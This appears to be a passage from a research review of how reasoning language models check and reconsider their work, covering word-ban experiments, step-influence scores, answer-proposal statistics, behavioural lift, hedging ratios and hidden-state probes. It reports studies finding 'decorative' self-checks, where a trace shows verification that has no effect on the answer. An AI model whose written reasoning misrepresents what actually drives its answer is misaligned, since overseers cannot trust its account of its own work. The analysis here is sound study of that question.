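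Qian and colleagues' word selection may have favoured connectives. They analysed only about 500 tokens of each trace, a small fraction of a typical AIME trace, and models often open with phrases such as "Okay, so" or "First, let". The comparison with random tokens is also weak, because most tokens in a large vocabulary hardly ever appear in a mathematics solution, and banning words the model would not have used has no effect. Yu and colleagues' frequency-matched words are a fairer control, and banning those reduced accuracy in several cases.

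Most of the models in Qian's study were fine-tuned on R1's traces, the kind of training that Wang and colleagues associate with larger losses in accuracy. Qian and colleagues also sampled at temperature zero, so the model always wrote the most probable token, while Yu and Ding used 0.6. The training or the sampling might have made the models more fragile. Accuracy did not fall steadily as more words were banned, and it sometimes recovered. Qian and colleagues found that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead, because their ban covered only one spelling.

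### Scoring a whole step

A single word is short compared with the check that follows it, which may run to several sentences. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure how much each step, usually a sentence, influences the answer. They alter a step by adding a small random amount between −3 and 3 to its numbers, or delete it if it has none. They then stop the trace, add the cue "The final result is" and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full trace.

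The simplest test would alter only the step in question. But a check often repeats a result that earlier steps have already established, so altering it may change nothing even if the model used it. Zhao and colleagues therefore alter each step in two settings. With C for the original earlier steps, C′ for the same steps with altered numbers, s for the step, s′ for its altered version and y for the model's answer, the score is

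½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ).

The first difference shows whether the answer needs the step when the rest is intact. The second shows whether the step can support the answer when the rest is wrong. In an invented example, a check in the seating problem recalculates 17 × 24 and gets 408. Altering the check lowers the probability of the right answer, 51, from 0.98 to 0.96 if the earlier working is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 if that working is corrupted. The score is ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, although the first difference alone would suggest that the check hardly mattered.

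Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven models ranging from 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters. Influential steps were rare. In a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces, an average of only 2.3% of reasoning steps on AIME problems scored above 0.7.

Some self-checks had practically no influence. In a geometry problem, a model had already found a side of 4.14 inches when it wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculated it to seven decimal places. The result again rounded to 4.14, and every sentence of the check scored below 0.005. In a trigonometry problem, changing the numbers in a check shifted the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. They also found cases where the earlier numbers were corrupted and the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

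These results are good evidence that a correct-looking check can leave the answer unchanged, but they don't establish that the model failed to process the check. In the second test, a single intact sentence contradicts a trace of altered numbers. A model that processed the sentence but followed the altered numbers would get the same low score as one that ignored the sentence. A high score is also ambiguous, because the formula uses absolute differences and so counts a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer as much as one that supports it. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and developed it mainly on mathematics.

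### Resampling a step

Altering numbers by hand also puts text into the trace that the model might never have written, which brings back the problem of surprise. Resampling avoids this by cutting the trace just before a step and letting the model continue many times. Some continuations will begin with a check, and the experimenter can compare how often these and the others end in the right answer.

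This comparison is better controlled than Liu and colleagues' comparison of complete responses with and without reflection, because everything up to the cut is identical and whether a check comes next depends only on random sampling.

A check that is missing from the next sentence may still appear two sentences later in other words, much as models replaced banned markers with other wording. If so, the comparison will underestimate the check's effect. Macar and colleagues use repeated resampling to measure a sentence's resilience, meaning how persistently its content reappears.

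High resilience alone would not show that a model had detected an error, because model B's habitual check would also keep reappearing. The experimenter would have to resample both versions of the trace, as in the paired test.

### Easy and hard problems

A step's influence depends on how difficult the problem is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step in the trace, removed everything after it and let the model continue. They counted how often it ended with a wrong answer.

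When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the written steps of Gemma-2-9B, a model without special reasoning training, it gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of grade-school word problems and 64.5% of harder multi-step arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose similarly, from about 12% to 78%. How much the numbers were changed made little difference. Among multiple-choice questions in the same format, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a category called global facts. They conclude that written steps constrain the answer more as a model approaches the limit of its competence.

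Part of this pattern may arise because some solutions are fragile. On hard problems, almost any change might lead to a wrong answer if the model had barely found the right one. Altering numbers in logic problems still led to wrong answers in 18.9% of cases, even though the numbers were mostly irrelevant. Testing a harmless rewording of the same step would show how much of the effect comes from the error.

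A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces went wrong much less often, in 2.7% to 16.8% of cases depending on the problem set. But Jia and Mu altered steps in the solution this model wrote after its reasoning trace, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other two models.

Problem difficulty helps explain why banning markers has such mixed effects. If a model can solve a problem whatever its trace contains, removing a check will rarely matter. The smaller Qwen3 models in the NoWait study fit this idea, since their losses were larger on the harder competitions. Yu's models fit it less well, because the token ban also lowered their scores on grade-school problems by 3.0 and 1.7 points.

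Jia and Mu's study also shows how uncertain judgements about unmarked checking can be. They asked a language model to sort the recoveries into those that mentioned the error and those that silently bypassed it. The model labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of the same responses as silent, depending on the wording of the instructions. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample that also included failures, but their consensus matched the study's original labels on only 76.0%. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to classify reflection, so their finding that checking survives is more reliable than any exact share.

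### What deletion reveals about a detected error

Suppose an experimenter bans "wait" and similar words in both models from the seating problem. Model A detects the slip before it writes anything about it, so it might write "That should be 408" and continue correctly. Its accuracy would then stay the same, even though its "wait" did reflect a detected error. Model B rechecks because the phrase "let me check that" prompts it to. Without the phrase, it may keep using 398 and get the answer wrong, even though its markers never reflected a detected error.

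In this example, the ban harms only the model without error monitoring. But it could harm model A if that model needed the written word to keep its attention on the slip, and it could leave model B unharmed if that model checked its sums without any cue. A change in accuracy therefore measures how useful the word is to the model, not what caused the model to write it. The step scores have the same limitation, because model B's habitual recalculation would score highly whenever it happened to repair a mistake.

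Banning the markers can reveal more about detection when combined with the paired test. Both models would continue from 398 and from 408 with their usual markers banned, and annotators blind to the version would look for objections phrased in other words. If a model still objected after 398 but hardly ever after 408, it would be responding to something about the slip, and that response would not depend on the banned words. The experimenter would still need the correct but unexpected step to control for surprise.

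## Whether backtracking comes when the answer is wrong

Researchers can study a model's own mistakes, instead of planted ones, by looking at the answers it proposes along the way. An answer proposal is a sentence in the trace that states a possible final answer, such as "so each usher looks after 51 seats". A program can check each proposal against the correct answer, and the rest of the trace shows whether the model stopped there or reconsidered.

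Backtracking is well calibrated if the model reconsiders wrong answers often and right answers seldom. There are four possible cases.

| | The model reconsiders | The model keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is wrong** | A chance to repair it | A missed error |
| **The answer is right** | A needless check, and a risk of losing the right answer | A correct stop |

A model can also reconsider at the right moment and still not find the right answer. So it matters how often reconsidering turns a wrong answer into a right one (the repair rate, r) and how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one (the loss rate, l). The effect on accuracy is

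change in accuracy = (1 − a) × h × r − a × f × l,

where a is the accuracy before any reconsidering, h is the share of wrong answers that the model reconsiders, and f is the share of right answers that it reconsiders.

Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and reconsidering corrects 25% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. If the model reconsiders 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, it gains 3.0 percentage points of accuracy and loses 0.4, for a net gain of 2.6. If it reconsiders 60% of both, it gains 3.0 points and loses 2.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Accuracy improves in both cases, although backtracking depends on whether the answer is wrong only in the first.

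### Hard problems attract both markers and mistakes

The simplest way to study natural traces is to compare the accuracy of those with and without markers. The two can differ greatly in accuracy even if markers don't track errors among problems of the same difficulty. For example, suppose 100 traces on easy problems are 90% right and 20% contain a marker, while 100 traces on hard problems are 30% right and 80% contain a marker. Even if traces with and without a marker are equally accurate within each group, combining the groups gives 42% accuracy with a marker and 78% without, because markers are more common on hard problems.

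| | With a marker | Right | Without a marker | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All problems | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

Pooling easy and hard problems makes markers look like a strong sign of failure, because traces with markers are correct 42% of the time and traces without them 78%. The whole gap arises because most traces with markers are attempts at hard problems. Comparing traces of the same problem avoids this by holding difficulty constant.

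D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for shifts, meaning points where a model abandons one strategy for another, on three kinds of task: mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. In 723,200 traces from their smallest model, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. But the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, and the published rates imply that about 83% of the shifts occurred on those puzzles, so we can learn very little about shifts from the accuracy gap across all three tasks.

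Difficulty also distorts the comparison within a single task. On mathematics problems, traces with a shift were 18.35 points less accurate. Comparing traces of the same problem and adjusting for temperature reduced the difference to 8.3 points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate, but the same adjustments reduced the difference to 3.3 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

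*Know When to Stop* found that phrases that abandon an approach, such as "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones. The same caution applies here, because models may well abandon more approaches on problems that they would fail anyway.

Even within one problem, models may change strategy more often on attempts that have already gone badly, so the shift may not have caused the remaining 8.3-point difference. Resampling from a single point in a trace would also control for this.

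### What models do after their first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what happens between successive answer proposals. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model found the lines that proposed an answer, and a program checked each answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of 426 sampled proposals.

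Between one proposed answer and the next, a model can confirm a right answer, repeat a wrong one, correct a wrong one, replace one wrong answer with another, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. In over 90% of cases, the model repeated its previous answer. It replaced a wrong answer with a right one usually in less than 2% of cases. The text after the first proposed answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to average accuracy.

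These figures depend on how many wrong answers there were to correct, so they don't by themselves show that reconsidering is almost useless. For example, a model that proposes the same right answer seven times adds six confirmations to the count. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers instead gives the net share of wrong first answers that had become right by the end.

| Model | Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net | Proposals per trace |
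|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OlympiadBench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% | 3.0 |

On MATH-500, the easiest of the tests, Qwen3-8B proposed nearly 3,000 more answers after its first ones. These produced a net gain of only 26 right answers, about 0.9% of the additional proposals, but that gain removed two thirds of the initial errors. Proposing more answers can therefore be mostly redundant and still correct most mistakes.

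The two-thirds figure may be too high. Few first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so if the language model sometimes mistook an intermediate result for an answer, those false errors could account for a large share of the repairs. Qwen3-8B scored 94.4%, rather than 92.2%, when Kang and colleagues used a trained detector to stop it at its first proposed answer. On that basis, continuing repaired about 54% of the errors.

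On AIME 2025, reconsidering corrected far fewer errors. In a few cases, models also became less accurate after their first answer. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 96.4% to 95.8%, and a smaller model trained on its outputs fell from 92.8% to 90.7%.

The number of proposals doesn't rise with the rate of wrong first answers. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong four times as often on AIME 2025 as on MATH-500, but it made fewer further proposals on AIME 2025. Six of the eight models made more proposals on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. Good calibration would produce the reverse pattern across tests, though averages for a whole test can't show whether a model reconsiders more on a given problem when its answer is wrong.

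On hard problems, models might do more of their checking before they propose any answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each step and counted checks throughout the trace. In all four models they tested, the share of steps that reflected on the model's own reasoning was highest on MATH-500, so earlier checking doesn't seem to explain the pattern. However, a share can again overstate the checking in short solutions.

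Long and colleagues also separated rethinking, where the model changes its approach, from rechecking, where it verifies an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B, 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the result. Whether the remaining 5–15% is high or low depends on how often the intermediate results were wrong. If 5% of them were wrong and a recheck always found the error, rechecks at random places would correct something 5% of the time, so a rate of 10% would mean that the model's rechecks landed on errors twice as often as random ones.

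Some evidence suggests that models recheck their work where an error is predictably unlikely. Long and colleagues built a program that looked up similar past rechecks and prompted the model to move on if those had rarely turned up an error. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with comparable accuracy.

### Training improves the first answer more than the repairs

Kang and colleagues tested whether training on examples teaches models to correct wrong answers. They cut off traces containing many proposed answers after the first through the sixth, then fine-tuned two models on each version, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on traces with six proposed answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reconsideration. The longer traces may have helped by showing the models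 several ways to solve each problem.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer was replaced by a right one, from none to all. After the trained models proposed a wrong answer, their next proposal was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, with no trend as the share increased. Training on successful corrections apparently doesn't teach a model to correct itself, at least with this many traces and for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

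Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gains from later reconsidering grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points. But ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it doesn't separate the reasoning that led to a right answer from the reasoning that led the model to abandon it.

*Know When to Stop* describes a training method that divides each trace at its answer proposals, rewards stretches that lead to a right proposal and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. The paper uses the term "answer drift" for a trace that reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 0.5 points higher than with one standard algorithm and 1.3 points higher than with another. Correct traces also contained about twice as many passages in which the model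 noted and resolved a contradiction (0.92 per trace against 0.47). The accuracy gains are small, but they suggest that training can change when a model reconsiders by rewarding that timing directly.

### Before and after the answer settles

A model may settle on an answer before it states one. To track this, Hwang and colleagues cut traces at many points, prompted the model for an answer at each, and measured the probability it gave to the correct one. In traces that reached the right answer, this probability often rose suddenly. They located the jump at the point where the average rose most between the four measurements before it and the four after it.

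They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. A rethink comes while the model is still unlikely to give the right answer, and often introduces an objection or another possibility. A recall comes when the right answer is already probable, and often introduces a double check. In the four-cell table, a recall counts as reconsidering a right answer, but a rethink doesn't quite count as reconsidering a wrong one, because the model may not have settled on any answer yet.

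The labels depend only on where a "wait" occurs, so they don't show whether it has any effect. Every trace has a point of largest increase, and any "wait" before that point is labeled a rethink, even if it is only a learned phrase. A better clue is how often the largest increase comes soon after a "wait". Hwang and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned from the same base on R1's traces. R1-32B learned from about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B from about 1,000.

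The model with less training wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits" as R1-32B and a similar number of recalls. But a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the right answer. The difference in counts would explain only part of this, a factor of roughly 1.5, because a trace with one such rise and more "waits" will have a smaller share of them near the rise.

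This suggests that a small set of traces can teach a model to write "wait" without teaching it when the word is useful. The evidence is correlational, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report how often a jump follows a randomly chosen earlier point in the trace, which would show whether "wait" signals that an answer is near or is just a frequent word. In a separate test, they banned the words most associated with wrong answers, including "wait", "alternatively" and "but". Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B but rose slightly for s1.1-32B, from 70.2% to 71.2%. These results fit the same interpretation, although the banned words also included "in" and "if".

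### Rare changes of strategy

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted shifts, a stricter category than "waits" because the model has to change its approach. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and sampled more than a million traces at many stages of training. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of the traces.

On MATH-500, traces with a shift were less accurate in every model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right in 28.2% of traces with a shift and 66.1% of those without. The figures were 28.2% and 45.7% for Llama 3.1-8B, and 33.8% and 65.8% for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested without further training. These gaps are not adjusted for problem difficulty. More training did not make shifts helpful in the smallest model, and shifts were not reliably useful when the model was uncertain.

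The researchers also looked for genuine "aha moments". They counted a shift as one only if earlier versions of the model had failed on the problem and rarely shifted on it, and if traces with a shift now did better than the average trace. Such cases were very rare even with lenient thresholds.

The smallest model produced about 69% of the traces. It was a weak reasoner, with accuracy on MATH-500 rising only from 31% to 35% during training, and the prompt limited each mathematics response to 750 tokens. In Kang's study, Qwen3-8B used an average of 2,522 tokens on the same kind of problem before proposing its first answer. A model with so little space has few chances to change strategy and finish the new attempt, so the low rate and poor results may not apply to models that reason at length.

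The shifts weren't entirely spontaneous either. The mathematics prompt told the model to try again if it found an error, and the crossword prompt told it to begin its next attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed.

The study used GPT-4o to identify shifts. Its labels had good agreement with those of the majority of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But a program first discarded traces without an explicit cue such as "wait", so the study counts silent changes of strategy as no shift. The study also gives two incompatible rates for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so its results for that model are best left aside.

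### Forcing a second look

The 8.41-point gain from telling models to reconsider comes from the same study and is the average over all 320,000 pairs of attempts on MATH-500. The gain was larger among the fifth of attempts with the highest entropy. Because every answer got a second pass, h and f in the formula are both 1, and the published counts give the repair and loss rates directly.

| | MATH-500 | Crosswords |
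|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first pass → second pass | 32.21% → 40.62% | 9.70% → 10.15% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 50,574 | 5,380 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 23,500 | 5,004 |
| Repair rate | about 23% | about 7% |
| Loss rate | about 23% | about 62% |

On MATH-500, the second pass overturned right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Accuracy improved because the first pass had produced about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On crosswords, the model changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers that corrections slightly outnumbered losses. Triggering a "wait" therefore helped even though the model showed little ability to tell which answers needed changing.

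A second attempt without the cue can't explain the 8.41-point gain on MATH-500. If the second pass were just another random attempt under the same conditions, repairs and losses would balance on average. At a temperature of zero, the second attempt would be identical to the first.

That still leaves several possible causes. The cue includes an instruction to work step by step as well as to reconsider, and any extra sentence might change the model's approach. If the second pass continues from the first attempt, the model also gets more than the original 750 tokens. The researchers' tests of three other cues with similar meanings show that the exact wording isn't essential. A neutral sentence such as "Here is the solution again" would be a better control, because it would give the model the same second chance without suggesting that anything was wrong.

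### Behavioural lift

Studies of traces often ask which behaviours go with right answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measure this with behavioural lift:

lift = P(right | behaviour present) − P(right | behaviour absent).

If a model is right in 70% of traces with self-correction and 60% of those without, the lift of self-correction is +10 points. Lift is an association, and when it is calculated across different problems, it includes the effect of problem difficulty.

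The researchers had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 models. Self-correction means revising an earlier step, uncertainty means expressing doubt or confusion, and confidence calibration means expressing a level of certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning. Most of the comparison models in the table are related models without training in long reasoning. The last column compares traces of the same question from one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times.

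| Behaviour | Share of MATH-500 traces: reasoning / comparison models | Lift, all text models | Difference on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% / 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Uncertainty | 43.5% / 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% / 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models correct themselves and express doubt much more often, but these behaviours don't have the highest lift. Expressed doubt has negative lift across different questions, but for this model, a trace with doubt was no more likely to be wrong than another trace of the same question without it. This is what one would expect if hard questions cause both doubt and mistakes.

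Even among traces for the same question, those with self-correction were clearly more likely to end in a right answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy after shifts even on the same problem, but the two results may not conflict. A shift abandons a strategy, while self-correction revises a step, and Qwen3-4B is a much more capable reasoner than their smallest model. Nyandwi and colleagues also found that, among traces with at least one detected fault, those with self-correction ended in a right answer 39 points more often, so self-correction matters most in traces that contain a fault.

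In a series of models that reason about images, the lift of self-correction on mathematics questions fell from +30.0% at 2 billion parameters to +5.9% at 32 billion, while the lift of confidence calibration rose from +57.7% to +68.7%. The largest reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3% of responses. A larger model makes fewer mistakes on the same questions, so more of its revisions may concern details that would not have changed the answer. Its revisions may also cluster on the questions it finds hardest. We can't tell these explanations apart without comparing the same questions at each size.

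The results for confidence calibration call for more caution because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the traces. A model that gives a wrong answer but admits that its reasoning is weak is well calibrated. Yet GPT-4o gave the confidence calibration label to only 0.6% of the wrong traces from text models, and 99.6% of the traces with that label were right. The label looks very much like a judgement that the solution is good. It was also rare in traces that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so it doesn't just reflect whether the final answer was right. But knowing the answer probably makes faulty reasoning easier to spot too. A judge that hadn't seen the answer would provide a fairer test.

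Nyandwi and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, which raised the share of MATH-500 traces containing expressions of doubt from 55.0% to 97.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%, and on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions it fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. The instruction also changed other aspects of the traces, so the added doubt may not be the only cause of the loss. Still, the results show that more expressions of doubt don't automatically lead to more useful checking.

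### When hedging predicts mistakes

Wording can still help to predict which answers are wrong. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, calculate a hedge-to-verify ratio from a finished trace:

ratio = number of hedging expressions / (number of verification expressions + 1).

A trace with six hedges such as "maybe" and two checks such as "let me verify" has a ratio of 2. Without the checks, the ratio would be 6. The idea is that doubt is more worrying when the model doesn't follow it up. Models differ in vocabulary, so a program compiles separate lists of these expressions for each one, using 90 traces and no information about which were right.

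Across three sets of questions and seven models, the ratio separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.75. The models' stated confidence scored about the same, and the two together reached 0.79. Length alone scored 0.70.

The clearest result is that traces without any hedging were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. They made up 25.4% of the total, which implies that traces with some hedging were still right about three quarters of the time. A hedge is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, while the absence of any hedging is fairly strong evidence of a right answer.

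Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 apparent failures among the unhedged traces and attributed 46 of them to faulty marking or ambiguous questions. They put the corrected accuracy at 99.4%. That is probably too high, because they checked only the failures, and faulty marking can also mark a wrong answer as correct.

The usefulness of the signal varies greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53.3% of its traces, and 98.1% of these were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven traces without hedges, and four of these were right. For both of these models and for Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, so the number of hedges may depend as much on how the provider condenses a trace as on the model's uncertainty.

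Much of the signal probably comes from difficulty, since the method compares answers to different questions. The signal is still useful to someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check, because hard questions are worth double-checking. But a model like C in the seating problem, which expresses doubt whenever a question is hard, could score well without detecting any mistakes.

### Reflection on an open-ended task

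Most of this evidence comes from questions with a single correct answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to come up with new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and could not copy a question already on the test. The models invented questions in half of the sessions and looked for suitable existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

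On the first attempt, 23.0% of the items met the rules. The researchers then gave each model its failed items, asked it to explain what had gone wrong and let it try again. The share of valid items rose to 44.1%, but the model repeated the same kind of fault in 80.8% of the failures the researchers had categorised. Models marketed for reasoning improved no more than the others.

Among second attempts that failed, 88.8% repeated the earlier fault when the model simply tried again, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% when it had its own keywords, explanation or instructions to follow. The small difference made by the models' own advice is more informative than the high rates, which would be unsurprising if most failures were of one kind. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having another attempt.

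The experiment measures repair after someone else has identified the failure, not whether a model reconsiders at the right time. Weatherhead and colleagues returned only the failed items and kept the valid ones, so the pass rate could not fall, and we don't know how often models would have spoiled valid items. Three language models marked the items, and their collective verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones (kappa = 0.54). Some repeated faults may also come from missing knowledge, because a model that doesn't realise a trick question already exists cannot avoid copying it, however carefully it reflects.

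## Reading the model's internal state for signs of doubt

A probe uses a model's activations rather than its written text, so it can detect a signal of doubt even where the trace contains no hedges or checks to count.

### How to train a probe

The probe of Yuan and colleagues is a simple example. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, write one trace for each of 100 MATH-500 problems. They labelled a trace 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and saved the activations at its last token. The probe turns those activations into a probability p that the answer is wrong. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

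average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + ‖w‖² / 2C,

where y is the label and C is a constant. The first term penalises confident wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Each layer of this model has 2,048 activations per token and there are only 100 traces, so without the second term a probe could fit the training labels perfectly by chance.

The researchers trained a probe on each of several layers, holding back a fifth of the traces at a time for testing, and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. Some scores are high by chance, and choosing the highest tends to select those, so the final test needs new problems, of which Yuan and colleagues used 200.

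Performing well on new problems doesn't show what information the probe uses. One check is whether the probe beats a classifier trained on the text alone. Another is to compare it with an identical probe trained on altered labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control, shuffling labels among activations from the same position in a trace. Because success rates differ between positions, the control probe can still learn how often each position leads to success, but nothing else. The real probe's AUROC minus the control's shows how much the real probe has learned beyond that.

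### Right and wrong answers along the way

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied this method to the intermediate answers of reasoning models. They started a new chunk of the trace wherever a paragraph contained an expression such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". A language model then found the answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong, and the probe took the activations at the chunk's last token as input.

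The probes generally reached an AUROC above 0.7, though the one for an 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 30 problems. The probes' probabilities were mostly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers given an 80% chance of being correct were correct. A probe trained on MATH worked as well on grade-school problems as one trained on grade-school problems. But a probe trained on grade-school problems scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so there may be no single signal of correctness that holds for every subject.

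The probe could also partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe's accuracy rose from 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk to 79% at the end. About 77% of the answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have done almost as well as the final 79%. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of the chunk is better evidence, because guessing the more common label doesn't raise it.

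The chunks also allow a rough check on the markers. This model's MATH traces had about six and a half chunks each. Even if every trace ended on a right answer, at least 72% of the answers that the model went on to reconsider must also have been right. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was 85% confident, which saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of that information. But the model may have no usable signal of this kind. The probe learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, and the model doesn't have to combine the same activations in the same way.

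### A signal at the first step

On the 200 new problems, Yuan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five separate attempts and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 while the probe estimated the chance of error at above one half.

The result for the first step is less certain. The AUROC of 0.787 comes from 89 traces, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. Yuan and colleagues say that the first step captures 98% of the full trace's performance, but the baseline for that figure is the full-trace score of 0.800 on those 89 traces, not 0.953. They don't explain why the same kind of probe scored so much lower on those traces.

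Their text classifier, which reached 0.590, was also at a disadvantage because it was given only the words of the first step, whereas the activations at the end of that step also reflect the question. Some of the gap may therefore come from information readable in the question itself. The classifier was also crude, since it used only word frequencies.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, built a stronger text classifier for two Qwen3 reasoning models, using eleven features of the whole trace, including how often the model verified and backtracked. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one, while the probe of the models' activations reached 0.81 for both. The probe's advantage was only 0.03 to 0.04, compared with almost 0.20 in Yuan's study.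 This shows how much the apparent size of a hidden signal can depend on the text classifier, but it doesn't refute Yuan's result for the first step, because the models and the amount of text differed.

Yuan's results also varied greatly between models. Across nine models, AUROC in the initial tests ranged from 0.669 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B. Five models scored above 0.9, but only two of those have results on new problems. The 3-billion-parameter model kept its high score, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.918 to 0.724.

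The score for the 72-billion-parameter model is suspicious for another reason. The model solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 62%. A larger model from the same family should not be that much worse at mathematics, so many of its traces may have been marked wrong because they ran out of space or gave the answer in the wrong format. A probe at the last token could easily detect an unfinished trace without any information about the reasoning.

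### Predicting failure and detecting an error

Yuan and colleagues call their finding "hidden error awareness" and write that the model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed. They also say that the signal comes before any error appears in the text. If so, it must be predicting failure rather than detecting an error. However, they don't report checking the first steps for errors. If some did contain errors, the signal didn't always come first, and the probe may have been detecting those errors.

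A probe can predict a model's failures even if the model doesn't represent its own chance of success. If a model often fails at geometry and its activations show that a problem is about geometry, a probe trained on traces labeled correct or incorrect will learn to give geometry problems a high error score. The probe learns the link between geometry and failure from the labels, and the model itself may not represent that link.

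To rule this out, researchers can compare right and wrong traces of the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why the usual AUROC cannot do this job. AUROC is based on pairs of one right and one wrong trace, and the pairs can be split into two groups:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both traces answer the same problem. With one trace per problem, as in Yuan's main tests, λ is zero. A score that reflected only the difficulty of each problem could then be very high.

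Bulut tested a probe on a public dataset of 256 traces for each of 128 problems, with all traces written by a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong traces, it scored 0.496, no better than guessing, and it was still at chance after 512 tokens. Scoring each trace only by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.981 across problems.

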